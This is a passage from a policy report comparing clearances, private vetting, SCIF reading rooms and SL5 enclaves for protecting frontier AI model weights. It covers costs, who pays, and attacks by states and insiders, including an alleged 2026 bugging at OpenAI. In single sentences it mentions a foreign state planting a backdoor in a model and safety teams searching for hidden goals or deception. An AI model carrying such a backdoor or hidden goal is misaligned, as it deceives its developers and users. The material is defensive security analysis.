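About 80% of the workers the government vets start work on a preliminary decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data for that estimate. Starting work doesn't by itself let someone read classified information. Fernley's staff would need temporary eligibility to do that, which normally lasts up to a year. Federal regulations (eCFR) allow it only for citizens about whom nothing has raised doubts. The agency responsible for any intelligence compartment decides separately whether to admit them. Contractors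 have complained to NISPPAC that these SCI approvals are slow, which is a nuisance for a team of five but could seriously delay a staff of 1,000.

Fernley also can't get clearances for people who might be useful later. The rule in the eCFR limits requests to the minimum number of employees and forbids companies from building up "a cache of cleared employees". Each person must need classified information for a classified contract. A company with a private enclave therefore can't use clearances as a background check on the people who guard its unclassified weights.

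### The citizenship rule

Someone who isn't a US citizen can't get a clearance, even with a green card. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* describes one exception, called a Limited Access Authorization, which allows access up to Secret for a single project and ends when the project does. The applicant must have rare skills that a government contract urgently needs, and there must be no suitable citizen readily available. A senior official has to approve the request, and the company needs an export licence or a decision that the government may disclose the information.

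The exception doesn't cover Top Secret material, intelligence, or anything the government couldn't release to the applicant's own country. If officials classified Fernley's weights as Top Secret, no foreign researcher could work with them directly.

This could exclude a large part of the workforce. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023. That overstates the share without citizenship, because it includes immigrants who have become citizens and Americans who studied abroad. The companies don't publish their own figures.

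Figures for students measure citizenship more directly, but they cover people who may never join a frontier company. EIG's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* reports that 70% of full-time students in AI-related graduate programmes in the US are from other countries, and Lawfare reports that non-citizens earn most US doctorates in AI-related fields. Many of these students later become citizens, but that usually takes years. A reasonable guess is that half of a frontier company's researchers are US citizens, though the share could easily be 35% or 65%.

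Chinese researchers are particularly important. Just Security cites a finding that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 earned their first degree in China. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) calls Silicon Valley's fears of Chinese espionage "not unfounded". But shutting these researchers out is also a security risk, because they take what they know with them if they leave. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that they can now do frontier work in China, where such jobs were scarce five or ten years ago.

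### How many of 1,000 researchers could enter in a year?

Suppose Fernley has a facility clearance and a contract that justifies clearing its whole research staff for a Top Secret enclave. It submits the applications evenly over the first six months, and every case takes the average 243 days. Only the 67% of the staff who apply in the first 122 days get a decision within the year.

| Step | Assumption | Researchers left |
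|---|---|---|
| Research staff | | 1,000 |
| US citizens | 50% | 500 |
| Willing to apply | 85% | 425 |
| Decision within the year | 67% | 285 |
| Approved | 90% | 256 |

About a quarter of the researchers could enter by the end of the first year. If 35% of the researchers were citizens, 179 could enter by then, and if 65% were, 333 could. For a Secret enclave, the number would be about 353, because those clearance cases are processed faster.

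Citizenship limits Fernley's staffing much more than processing speed does. Even if the government met its 75-day target and all the applications finished in time, only about 380 people would get in. Temporary eligibility could bring some of them in sooner, but it wouldn't help the 500 who aren't citizens. Fernley would have to split its research teams or do without half of its staff on its most important model.

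### Five levels of private vetting

The SL5 draft avoids the citizenship rule by replacing government clearances with the company's own vetting. Thiergart and colleagues assign every job to one of five sensitivity levels, based on how much access it gives to protected models and critical systems. These job levels are separate from RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, which describe whole systems.

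All employees fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the questionnaire for clearance applicants, and the company checks their answers against sources it can lawfully use. Each level adds to the obligations of the one below.

| Sensitivity level | Extra vetting | What the employee also accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | None beyond the questionnaire and basic checks | Confidentiality and monitoring |
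| 3 | Deeper checks | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and references | Reporting travel, two-person approval |
| 5 | Interviews, as at level 4 | Special rules for handling weights, restrictions after leaving |

Monitoring also increases, from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits at level 1 to close observation of work on protected systems at level 5. The company repeats the vetting every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5.

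Two people must approve critical operations on protected models, and at least one must be a level 5 "custodian" if the operation involves weights. If someone wants to copy Fernley's weights onto an encrypted drive, Fernley could split the key between two employees so neither can unlock the file alone. A foreign intelligence service would then have to recruit both, or trick one into approving a theft. Thiergart and colleagues consider two-person approval especially important because private vetting may miss a spy.

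A related rule could be very expensive. Only level 5 staff may enter the guarded areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. The draft also puts every computer on the isolated research network in a guarded area. If Fernley had 100 custodians and 900 other researchers inside, and each custodian could escort ten people, escorting alone would take 90 of the 100 custodians. Fernley would have to vet nearly everyone at level 5, or the next draft would have to relax the rule for research offices.

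Vetting everyone is possible but slow. If each case takes 30 hours, vetting 1,000 researchers would take about 18 investigators a year. Re-vetting all 1,380 staff every 13 months would then mean about 1,270 cases a year.

The draft leaves post-employment restrictions to a separate document. Fernley could pay departing custodians through a long notice period and require them to keep its secrets after they leave. It would struggle to stop them from joining a rival, because California law voids most noncompete agreements.

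### What a private employer can't check

Federal law bars most private companies from giving job applicants lie-detector tests, but government agencies may require them for a clearance. Federal law also generally bars employers from preferring citizens to green-card holders unless a law or government contract requires that preference.

California makes secret background checks difficult. If Fernley hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant, it has to explain the scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the applicant ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared" with a candidate, according to Just Security. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether a company could do the monitoring they want in California,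 or in Illinois, which restricts the use of biometric data such as fingerprints.

The practical limits may be worse. Fernley can't search US intelligence files and may not be able to get police or bank records from another country. A recruit whom a foreign intelligence service has prepared for years could have a real employment history and excellent references.

For these reasons, Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5. They suggest the government might help through classified contracts, information-sharing or new legal powers. Mitch and colleagues also list wider access to government vetting as a policy option. IFP cites nuclear regulation as a precedent for changing employment law. Nuclear plant operators already send workers' fingerprints to the FBI through their regulator.

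A presidential memorandum of June 2026 listed help with personnel vetting among the ways agencies could support AI companies. Under Just Security's proposal, the government would keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access. This could work for foreign employees too, since it wouldn't require a clearance. But a researcher might lose access because of a mistake in a file that neither they nor Fernley could see.

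The government may also lack the staff to help. IFP wants CISA, working with DCSA, to develop the screening for AI companies. But CISA had about 250 prospective hires of its own awaiting clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Fernley could reasonably ask for government checks on the 40 people who handle its weights before asking for checks on 1,000 researchers.

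Private vetting also doesn't exempt foreign staff from export controls, as Anthropic's foreign employees found in June 2026. These controls generally don't treat green-card holders as foreign. Licence exceptions cover some technology for nationals of partner countries, but Just Security reports that there is none for Chinese nationals, who must apply individually. Just Security recommends matching the checks to the job, with simple screening for most employees and much closer scrutiny for the few who could move weights or disable a model's safeguards.

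### A working day inside

A researcher in Fernley's full enclave would leave their phone and laptop outside, pass through two interlocking doors and sit down at a wired computer. They couldn't search the web, download a software library or use a rival company's coding assistant. To read a new paper online, they would walk to a separate area whose computers have no connection to the isolated network.

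Imported code and data have to pass through the staging area, where people review what the software flags. If Fernley imported 100,000 files a day and the software flagged 1% of them, 20 reviewers could keep up by checking 50 files each. The draft also lets a company review only a sample. Fernley could avoid many delays by keeping screened copies of common libraries and papers inside, but a researcher who needed something released yesterday would still have to wait.

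Nobody could work from home. The draft allows research offices far from the data centre, so Fernley's staff wouldn't have to move to Texas, but each office needs the same guarded construction. If a training run fails at 3 a.m., the engineer who understands it can't log in from home. A six-hour wait on a cluster of 100,000 accelerators wastes 600,000 accelerator-hours, so Fernley would need experienced engineers on site overnight.

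AI could reduce some of these burdens. Fernley's own models can run on the isolated network, where they can write code and carry out experiments without a commute or an escort. They would still have no internet access, and the company would still have to test and sign any code that runs next to the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate how much slower research would be. Measurements from national laboratories or classified software projects would be a poor guide, because their staff may work with older tools and slower approval processes, while AI researchers run many short experiments and change their plans after each result. Adding a day of checks to an hour-long experiment would be far more disruptive than adding a day to a five-year project.

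The slowdown depends mostly on how much work has to happen next to the weights. If 5% of Fernley's experiments must run there and each takes three times as long, the average experiment takes 10% longer. If half must run there, the average experiment takes twice as long. Aschenbrenner's assumed 10% slowdown is therefore plausible for an enclave that most researchers rarely need to use, but optimistic for one that holds the whole research programme.

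### Reaching the weights from outside

Nevo argues that most research needs no direct access to the full weights. If so, most of it could be done outside the enclave. IFP's plan proposes interfaces that accept only requests vetted by security staff and limit how much data researchers can take out. The most flexible kinds of access would stay on an isolated network.

Suppose a Fernley researcher wants to know whether a new set of training examples makes the model better at chemistry. They send the examples and a training recipe through the interface. Approved software inside the enclave trains a copy of the model, tests it and returns the scores. The researcher never handles the weights, and the interface records the request. Fernley could run most tests of a model's behaviour this way, and could try new ideas on small models that don't need an enclave.

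This works less well for people who study what happens inside a model. Suppose Fernley's model has 100 layers, each of which produces 16,000 numbers for every token (a word or part of a word), stored at 2 bytes each. That makes 3.2 megabytes per token, which would take about 26 seconds to send out over a 1-megabit-per-second connection. A document of 10,000 tokens would take three days. These researchers need to run their analysis inside the enclave and take out only a summary, so the enclave could hinder safety teams that look for hidden goals or deception more than teams that only test answers.

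The interfaces also leave the company's methods exposed, and these are far harder to contain than weights, according to a later RAND report. A researcher working outside on an ordinary laptop still knows how Fernley trains its models. If Aschenbrenner is right that only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough, Fernley could bring just those teams inside. But it would have to move them before the idea spread through the company's chat channels and code.

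## What each design costs and who pays

A reading room would cost an AI company roughly $3.6 million over five years. An enclave around a one-gigawatt training cluster would add roughly $8.5 billion to the cost of the cluster. No AI company has published its costs for either, so both totals combine published prices with assumptions, and the enclave total could easily be wrong by half.

### A budget for a reading room

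Published prices for building a SCIF vary widely. Area Development puts the average at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges*, written after the 2025 changes to the shielding rules, reports that construction frequently costs more than $500 per square foot. ClearanceJobs counts only the cost of security above normal construction, which starts at $50 per square foot and can exceed $1,000 for a high-end facility.

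Small rooms cost more per square foot. Strategic Solutions Unlimited, a company that sells SCIFs, says the door, alarm, access system and project management cost the same for a shipping container as for a huge building. The middle budget for Fernley, the imaginary AI developer, therefore uses $750 per square foot for a 1,000-square-foot room.

| Item | Low | Middle | High | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
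| Construction | $350,000 | $750,000 | $1,500,000 | $350, $750 or $1,500 per square foot |
| Equipment | $50,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 | Safe, secure phone, computers, furniture |
| Advice and paperwork | $100,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 | Lawyers and consultants for the clearance and accreditation |
| **One-off total** | **$500,000** | **$1,100,000** | **$2,250,000** | |
| Security officer, per year | $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 | Half a post, a full post, or a senior full post |
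| Staff time, per year | $100,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 | Four others for 2, 4 or 8 hours a week |
| Rent and upkeep, per year | $50,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | Includes alarm response and repairs |
| **Yearly total** | **$250,000** | **$500,000** | **$900,000** | |
| **Five years** | **$1.75 million** | **$3.6 million** | **$6.75 million** | |

Only the construction prices come from published sources. Staff time is priced at $250 an hour for 50 weeks a year, about right for someone who costs Fernley $500,000 a year.

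Staff cost much more than construction. In the middle budget, the security officer and the other four users cost $2 million over five years, compared with $750,000 for construction. Volkov and colleagues expected something similar for their auditors' room, naming maintenance and inconvenience as the two main burdens. If Fernley's team stops getting useful briefings, the company can therefore save more by reassigning the staff than it spent on construction.

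This also limits how much Fernley can save by renting. Nooks, a company that runs shared classified offices, charges $500 per user per month, according to RADICL's *Nooks' Sean Blackman on Classified Infrastructure as a Service*, an interview with someone from the company. Fernley would pay $30,000 a year for five users. It would avoid paying for construction, equipment and its own space, but would still need the security officer, the advice and the staff time. Its five-year bill would fall by a third, to $2.4 million.

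Fernley wouldn't pay for the background investigations. The government pays for them, even for contractors' employees. ClearanceJobs explains that charging contractors would put smaller ones at a disadvantage. *What Sponsoring a Clearance Actually Costs a Company* puts the price of a Top Secret investigation at $5,890 in fiscal year 2026, up 10% from the year before. Fernley would pay the salaries of people waiting for their clearances, but this costs little if they have other work to do.

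### A budget for an enclave

The cost of AI data centres is usually given per gigawatt of electrical power their computers can use. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by Epoch AI, which researches the AI industry, estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware.

Other estimates range from $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. Foxconn, which manufactures AI servers, estimates up to $47 billion for a site using NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, with up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion from the research firm Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from NVIDIA. Bernstein thought NVIDIA's estimate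 was probably based on later, more expensive chips.

Nobody has published a measured figure for how much SL5 security would add, so the budget uses assumed premiums of 5%, 10% and 20%. The walls alone would probably add less than 5%. If the guarded area covered a million square feet, an extra $1,000 per square foot would come to $1 billion, or about 2% of the site's cost. Shielded cabinets for Foxconn's racks, at $500,000 per rack, would add another $1.8 billion. A 20% premium is plausible if the company also needs special chips, because a 10% increase in the price of the computing hardware would add $3 billion.

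The premium covers only what Fernley builds and buys. Three other costs follow from running the site as an enclave:

- **Staff.** Fernley's enclave for weights and methods needed 380 people besides researchers for 100,000 accelerators. A gigawatt of Foxconn's racks would hold about 250,000 at 72 per rack, so the budget allows for 1,000 people at $250,000 each. This is generous, since an ordinary data centre would employ some of them anyway.
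- **Delay.** The enclave opens three months late because of inspections and late parts, while its chips lose value.
- **Idle chips.** Slower repairs leave an extra 2% of the computing capacity unused.

Epoch AI's estimates provide a way to price the last two. A typical one-gigawatt site costs an estimated $8.5 billion a year, with the purchase price spread over the equipment's life. Epoch's assumptions about power use and prices imply an annual electricity bill of about $0.6 billion, most of which the operator wouldn't pay if the site were idle. Each idle month therefore wastes about $660 million.

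| Extra cost over five years, in billions | 5% premium | 10% premium | 20% premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and hardware | $2.2 | $4.4 | $8.8 |
| Staff | $1.3 | $1.3 | $1.3 |
| Three-month delay | $2.0 | $2.0 | $2.0 |
| Idle chips | $0.8 | $0.8 | $0.8 |
| **Total** | **$6.3** | **$8.5** | **$12.9** |

The table leaves out slower research, which could be the largest cost. If an enclave made research 10% slower, as Aschenbrenner assumed, and Fernley valued the loss at a tenth of the site's yearly cost, that would add $4.3 billion over five years. The loss could be far greater if a rival released a better model first.

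IFP doesn't break down its estimate of tens of billions of dollars, which fits these figures only if it includes the chips. A one-gigawatt site with a 10% premium would cost about $48 billion to build, but an unprotected site would cost nearly as much.

Amazon's government data centres are the closest real comparison. Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing for US government customers, including its Secret and Top Secret regions. That is about $38 billion per gigawatt, less than Epoch AI's figure for an ordinary site. Some of the capacity is for unclassified work and Amazon may use cheaper chips, so the lower figure doesn't show that security is free. It suggests that the choice of chips can affect the price more than security does.

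### The gap between the two budgets

With a 10% premium, the enclave's extra cost is about 2,400 times the cost of the reading room. The ratio is about 1,750 with a 5% premium and 3,600 with a 20% premium. If the delay were a year instead of three months, the ratio with a 10% premium would rise to about 4,000.

The ratio depends most on the size of the enclave. Suppose Fernley protected only a 10-megawatt site, with about 2,500 accelerators, where it could run a finished model but not train a new one. At the same cost per megawatt, a 10% premium would be $44 million. Delay and idle chips would add $28 million, and 100 extra staff would add $125 million over five years. The total of $197 million would be about 55 times the cost of the reading room. Staff would become the largest item, because even a small site needs guards all night.

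### What the company can charge to the government

The company pays for either design unless someone else agrees to. A company with government contracts may be able to recover part of the cost through them. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *31.205-29 Plant protection costs* lets contractors count guards' wages, depreciation on protective equipment and the necessary expenses of meeting military requirements as allowable costs.

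A contractor can recover only the share of these costs that belongs to its government work. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 31.2*, a cost can qualify if the company incurs it specifically for the contract or if the whole business needs it. A cost that benefits both the contract and other work can also qualify, but the company has to divide it in reasonable proportion to the benefits.

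Suppose Fernley earns $20 billion a year, 4% of it from contracts that reimburse its costs, and allocates its security spending across all its contracts in proportion to revenue. It could recover about $29,000 of the reading room's average yearly cost of $720,000, and $68 million of the enclave's $1.7 billion. Officials might also object that an enclave is an unreasonable expense for the work they are buying.

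Most AI companies would probably recover less, because they tend to sell access to their models at a fixed price. The government doesn't reimburse separate costs under a fixed-price contract, so Fernley would have to include the cost of security in its price and hope to win the sale anyway.

A standard contract clause, *Plant Protection* (1991), covers more of the cost of guarding against espionage. The contractor has to provide reasonable safeguards against ordinary theft and fire, and additional ones against espionage and sabotage. The government reimburses the contract's share of the cost of the additional safeguards. If Fernley trained a model entirely for the Pentagon under such a clause, it could claim much of the cost of protecting that work from Chinese spies. It would have a much weaker claim for a model it mostly sells to businesses.

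### Taxpayers, customers and investors

In a government-owned enclave, taxpayers pay for construction, but the size of the subsidy depends on the rent. If companies pay the market price for computing, taxpayers cover only the extra cost of security, about $8.5 billion over five years in the middle scenario. If companies use the site for free, taxpayers also pay for their chips. IFP's plan doesn't specify what companies would pay, and the difference is tens of billions of dollars.

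Amazon pays for the data centres first, then recovers the money from the agencies that use them. Taxpayers still pay in the end, but Amazon loses money if the agencies buy less computing than it expected. A frontier company could build an enclave on the same terms if an agency promised to rent part of it.

Customers pay if the company raises its prices. The enclave costs $1.7 billion a year, which is 20% of the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site, so a company would have to raise prices noticeably to recover it all. A rival without an enclave could charge less. Customers might also be paying to protect a model they can't use, since the SL5 draft keeps the most valuable models on an isolated network.

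Investors pay if the company accepts lower profits. They could afford $8.5 billion, which is less than 1% of the $965 billion at which they valued Anthropic. But they would see little evidence that an enclave had worked, because the accounts don't show the thefts it prevented. An investor who expects to sell within a year also has little reason to pay for protection that takes several years to build.

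### Why a company may spend too little

A company weighs the cost of security against its own losses from a theft, but much of the harm may fall on other people. Suppose the theft of Fernley's model would cost Fernley $20 billion and everyone else $80 billion, through cyberattacks or a lost military advantage. Suppose also that an enclave would lower the chance of theft over five years from 50% to 30%. On average, that would save $20 billion in total, of which Fernley's share is $4 billion. If the enclave costs $8.5 billion, it is a bad investment for Fernley even though the country would benefit overall.

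These numbers are invented, but the problem is common. Mitch and colleagues found that several industries had adopted compulsory security standards because companies in competitive markets kept spending too little. Repeated blackouts led to standards for the electric grid, and widespread fraud led to standards for payment cards. In an AI example from IFP, a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model for use in a future war. The backdoor doesn't reduce the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little financial reason to look for it.

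Competition makes this worse. For the $8.5 billion that Fernley spends on security, a rival could buy almost a fifth of a gigawatt of extra computing capacity. If that gives the rival a better model and customers choose it, Fernley loses business for doing what its government would like every developer to do. Fernley might be willing to pay for the security if it knew its rivals would too.

There is some evidence that companies had planned for relatively weak security. When Nevo wrote IFP's proposal, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. Companies have since changed their security plans, and a published plan may understate a company's actual security.

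The argument is limited because AI companies already have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property, and many can afford to. It also hardly applies to a reading room, whose middle budget of $3.6 million would cover less than four hours of running a one-gigawatt site. A large developer without a reading room is therefore more likely to lack a government sponsor than the money.

### The case against a subsidy

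If companies spend too little on security, the government could pay the difference. The objection is that taxpayers would be rewarding companies for creating a risk. Fernley chose to build a model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and it keeps the profits. On this view, the cost of guarding a model is part of the cost of making it, and a company that can't afford to guard a model shouldn't train it. A promise of public money could also increase the risk, because companies would wait for it instead of starting the security work themselves.

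Supporters of a subsidy can answer that defence against foreign states is normally the government's job. Car factories, for example, aren't expected to buy their own air defences. The public also suffers much of the harm from a theft, whether or not the company deserved help, so refusing to pay could leave the public worse off.

The factory comparison works for threats that only a government can deal with, such as a foreign agent the company can't identify, but not for guards, walls and locks, which companies in many industries buy for themselves. Public money is therefore best spent on things that many companies can share, including IFP's research, its small prototypes and tests by government hackers. If the government also pays for one company's building, it should ask for something in return, such as rent or the right to use part of the site.

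### How RAND's four approaches shift the bill

Mitch and colleagues describe four ways to improve security at AI companies: a legal mandate, a condition for selling to the government, certification by the industry, and voluntary cooperation. A different group pays under each one.

| Approach | Who has to pay | Why a company would comply | Security it aims for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Every high-risk developer | Fines, or suspension of training | Generally SL3 to SL4 |
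| Condition for federal use | Developers that want government sales | Access to contracts | Up to the equivalent of SL5 for Secret and Top Secret data |
| Industry certification | Developers that join | Reputation | Whatever the members agree |
| Voluntary cooperation | Nobody; the government funds its own help | Self-interest | No set level |

A mandate does the most to solve the problem of rivals who spend less. All American developers above a threshold would have to pay, so each could raise its prices without losing customers to the others, though foreign developers could still undercut them. Mitch and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10^26 training operations for the strictest tier. Taxpayers would pay for the inspectors, and governments don't always hire enough of them. The number of investigators enforcing US health privacy rules fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints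 rose substantially.

The mandate that Mitch and colleagues sketch wouldn't require a full SL5 enclave. If Congress did require one, the fines they suggest would be too small to enforce it. They suggest capping a company's total fines at a fixed share of its yearly revenue, such as 2%. For Fernley, that cap would be $400 million, less than a quarter of the enclave's yearly cost. The regulator's power to stop a training run would give companies a much stronger reason to comply, since a month with idle chips costs more than the maximum fine.

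Of the four designs, only a condition for federal use explicitly requires SL5, but a company can avoid it by giving up government sales. Fernley would have to spend $1.7 billion a year to keep contracts worth $800 million, so it would probably give them up unless the agencies agreed to pay more. Companies would also lose a current saving because, as Mitch and colleagues note, developers can sell models to agencies through an approved cloud service without applying the full set of security controls to their own development systems.

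Under industry certification, members share the cost of writing standards and training auditors. This may appeal to companies that want to spend more but fear being the only one to do so. However, a developer that refuses to join saves the money and loses only some reputation, so members have a reason to keep the requirements cheap to meet.

Voluntary cooperation costs companies least. Government hackers already test some defence contractors for free, and Mitch and colleagues suggest extending these tests to AI developers. This approach suits a reading room well, because the government provides the intelligence and the company pays little to receive it. Free advice would do little to reduce the $8.5 billion cost of an enclave, so the approach doesn't suit that design.

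### Small developers

Security costs are harder for a small company to bear. A start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend about 7% of it on the middle budget for a reading room, while the same budget would be a very small share of Fernley's revenue. The start-up may also need an accredited room before it can win the classified work that would pay for one.

Many defence suppliers have this problem. *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), cites a survey of more than 800 companies in which 44% called access to classified environments the greatest barrier to working with the government. It attributes this to approving each facility for a particular customer and contract, which stops companies from sharing the cost of a room. FAS wanted the Defense Department to make shared commercial rooms easier to use, and expected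 this to cost the department nothing because private providers would build them.

The government has since started to provide rooms itself. In September 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now also calls itself, announced about 50 mobile SCIFs for its suppliers, at sites including military bases and business support centres. It is unclear whether companies will have to pay to use them, according to *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors* (Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026). A small AI developer would still need a facility clearance, and the department might give defence projects priority over briefings about hackers.

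There is no similar way to make an enclave affordable. A small developer could rent part of a larger company's site, but it would have to trust a possible competitor with its weights. A mandate can reduce the burden by requiring less of companies that train smaller models, as Mitch and colleagues propose. That helps a small company only until it trains a model powerful enough to be worth stealing.

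### Who keeps the facility when the contract ends

A company that builds a reading room for one contract may be left with an expensive room and no classified material to read there. Contractors try to avoid this by negotiating the full lease but signing it only after they win the contract, according to Bisnow. An AI company can likewise wait to sign a lease until it has a threat-sharing agreement, and should ask for an agreement that lasts at least as long as the lease.

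The lease also determines whether the tenant must remove the room when moving out. Stolley and colleagues advise landlords who worry about damage to make the tenant restore the space at the end of the lease. An AI company should resist this term because the landlord may be glad to keep an accredited room, which can attract other government contractors. If the term stays in the lease, Fernley could have to pay to remove the room as well as to build it.

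When the government reimburses a contractor for a specific piece of equipment, such as a safe or encryption device, the government generally owns it. If the contractor pays for the equipment and recovers part of the cost through overhead, the contractor keeps it. Fernley should therefore buy anything it couldn't easily replace, such as the alarm system, with its own money.

For an enclave, who owns the building may matter more than who owns the chips. Epoch AI assumes in its model that servers wear out or become obsolete much sooner than the building. After a five-year contract, the site's owner would have a guarded building with a power supply and many outdated servers. If the government owns the site, the company has to find another secure site for its weights before it leaves. If the company owns it, the government may have paid for years of protection and have no right to use the site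 afterwards, unless it negotiated at the start an option to rent or buy it.

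## What each design protects, tested attack by attack

Only an enclave makes model weights hard to steal, and neither design reliably stops people from passing on ideas. A reading room stops almost nothing by itself, because it protects the government's reports rather than the company's work. Comparing an enclave with ordinary security improvements on an unclassified network is harder, because those improvements block many of the same attacks for far less money.

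RAND's 2024 catalogue lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to a military takeover, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them. Probably only a capable state could carry out eight of them. Extra spending against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another, so an excellent firewall is no help against a bribed employee. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the catalogue to algorithmic secrets and counts 44 routes. Six are new, and most of those exist because people can talk, overhear and remember.

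### Seven attacks on three versions of Fernley

The table compares three versions of Fernley, the imaginary AI developer. One has ordinary commercial security plus a reading room with regular briefings. Another has no reading room but has raised its unclassified security to about SL3 or SL4. The third keeps its weights and methods in a private enclave that follows the SL5 draft but is not legally classified.

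"Prevented" means the attack would normally fail even if nobody noticed it. "Detected" means the attack could work at first, but Fernley would have a fair chance of finding out. "Untouched" means the design makes no real difference to the attack. Nobody has tested the three designs side by side, so the ratings are judgments based on the published benchmarks. RAND's feasibility scores aren't enough to rate the designs, because its experts mostly scored attacks on an average technology company with only basic security.

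| Attack | Reading room alone | Hardening at SL3 or SL4 | Enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intrusion | Untouched: the room controls no other computers | Mostly prevented, except for a state's top-priority operations | Mostly prevented: no outside connection, and data leaves slowly |
| Employee copying weights | Untouched: the weights are elsewhere | Mostly prevented: staff use interfaces that make copying hard | Prevented, unless trusted staff cooperate |
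| Recruited researcher passing on ideas | Untouched | Sometimes detected; each person knows less | Sometimes detected; files stay inside but memories don't |
| Planted microphone | Mostly prevented in the room, untouched elsewhere | Detected, if someone searches the right rooms | Mostly prevented inside, untouched in other offices |
| Tampered component | Untouched without a specific warning | Sometimes detected by tests and supplier checks | Sometimes detected; theft is slower, but sabotage is still possible |
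| Pressure from a foreign investor | Mostly prevented for classified reports, untouched for weights | Untouched at SL3; partly prevented at SL4 by vetting investors | Partly prevented by the same vetting; walls don't help |
| Imitation through the public interface | Untouched | Sometimes detected from unusual use | Prevented for models kept inside, untouched for public ones |

For ideas, the middle column uses the third of the five levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define for algorithmic secrets. The fourth level already requires isolated networks and soundproof rooms, so it is hard to distinguish from an enclave.

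### Stealing the weights

Hardening and an enclave differ mainly in the attackers they can stop. Under RAND's definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce, SL3 is meant to stop about ten professionals who spend several months and up to $1 million, or an insider with fewer resources but good access. SL4 is meant to stop about 100 people with a year and $10 million, and SL5 is meant to stop 1,000 people with years and $1 billion. An enclave is therefore worth its extra cost only if some state would spend more than $10 million to steal Fernley's weights. That seems quite likely for a model that cost hundreds of millions to train.

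SL4 uses some of the enclave's methods, including isolated storage and a limit on outgoing data. But the rest of the company stays connected to the internet, so an intruder can still read its code and email. Some of RAND's experts thought limits on outgoing data were very useful and easy to live with, while others thought they were ineffective and damaging to legitimate work.

Preventing a theft, rather than detecting it afterward, matters more for weights than for most company secrets. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced groups such as state hackers last for years before anyone discovers them. A bank that finds a fraud late may still recover some money, but Fernley can't recall a copied model. This is the strongest argument for a limit on outgoing data that works even when nobody is watching.

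A breach at the password company LastPass began when an attacker exploited media software on an employee's personal computer, through a flaw the maker had fixed more than two years earlier. A company could block that route without an enclave by banning personal devices from sensitive work. An enclave goes further because nobody can reach its network from home.

Hardening also provides most of the protection against an employee who tries to copy weights. RAND does not include insiders among the attackers SL2 is meant to stop, and calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. From SL3 on, authorized staff use the model through software, without handling the weight file. Ending that direct access to the file gives Fernley the largest improvement. An enclave adds guards, searches and approval by two people, which are also valuable against a determined employee.

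### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of planting a recording device. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the device on about 30 September, plugged in behind a television in an executive conference room, where it had been for about two days. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. The engineer had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and had no authority to enter the room.

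Prosecutors also allege that the engineer was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for the engineer's wife and infant son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The arrest doesn't prove these allegations.

OpenAI's staff found the device quickly through ordinary security, and office cameras showed the engineer near the room on several dates. But the device may have recorded for about two days before they found it, and its contents were encrypted, which would make it harder for OpenAI to learn what had leaked.

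A SCIF would probably have prevented this attack, since nobody may bring in a recording device and few people have access. But a reading room might not have helped OpenAI. Fernley's executives would plan their products in a normal conference room, because most of the people they need in those meetings don't have clearances. They could use the SCIF for an unusually sensitive meeting, but admitting uncleared guests is too disruptive to do every day.

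An enclave has a similar gap. Its rules against microphones apply only inside the guarded area, where researchers work. If the chief executive describes the research to investors in an ordinary office across the street, the enclave does not protect that conversation. Fernley would have to hold its executives' meetings inside the enclave or protect their rooms separately.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed about soundproofing and similar measures. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money, whereas former intelligence staff mostly considered them essential against states. The OpenAI device supports the intelligence staff's view that microphones are a real threat, but it doesn't show that every company needs expensive rooms, because a blocked port and a daily search would have been enough in this case. RAND's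 benchmark for SL3 includes routine sweeps for unauthorized devices, but lists them among the measures for protecting weights, so a company could follow it carefully in its data centres without ever searching its meeting rooms.

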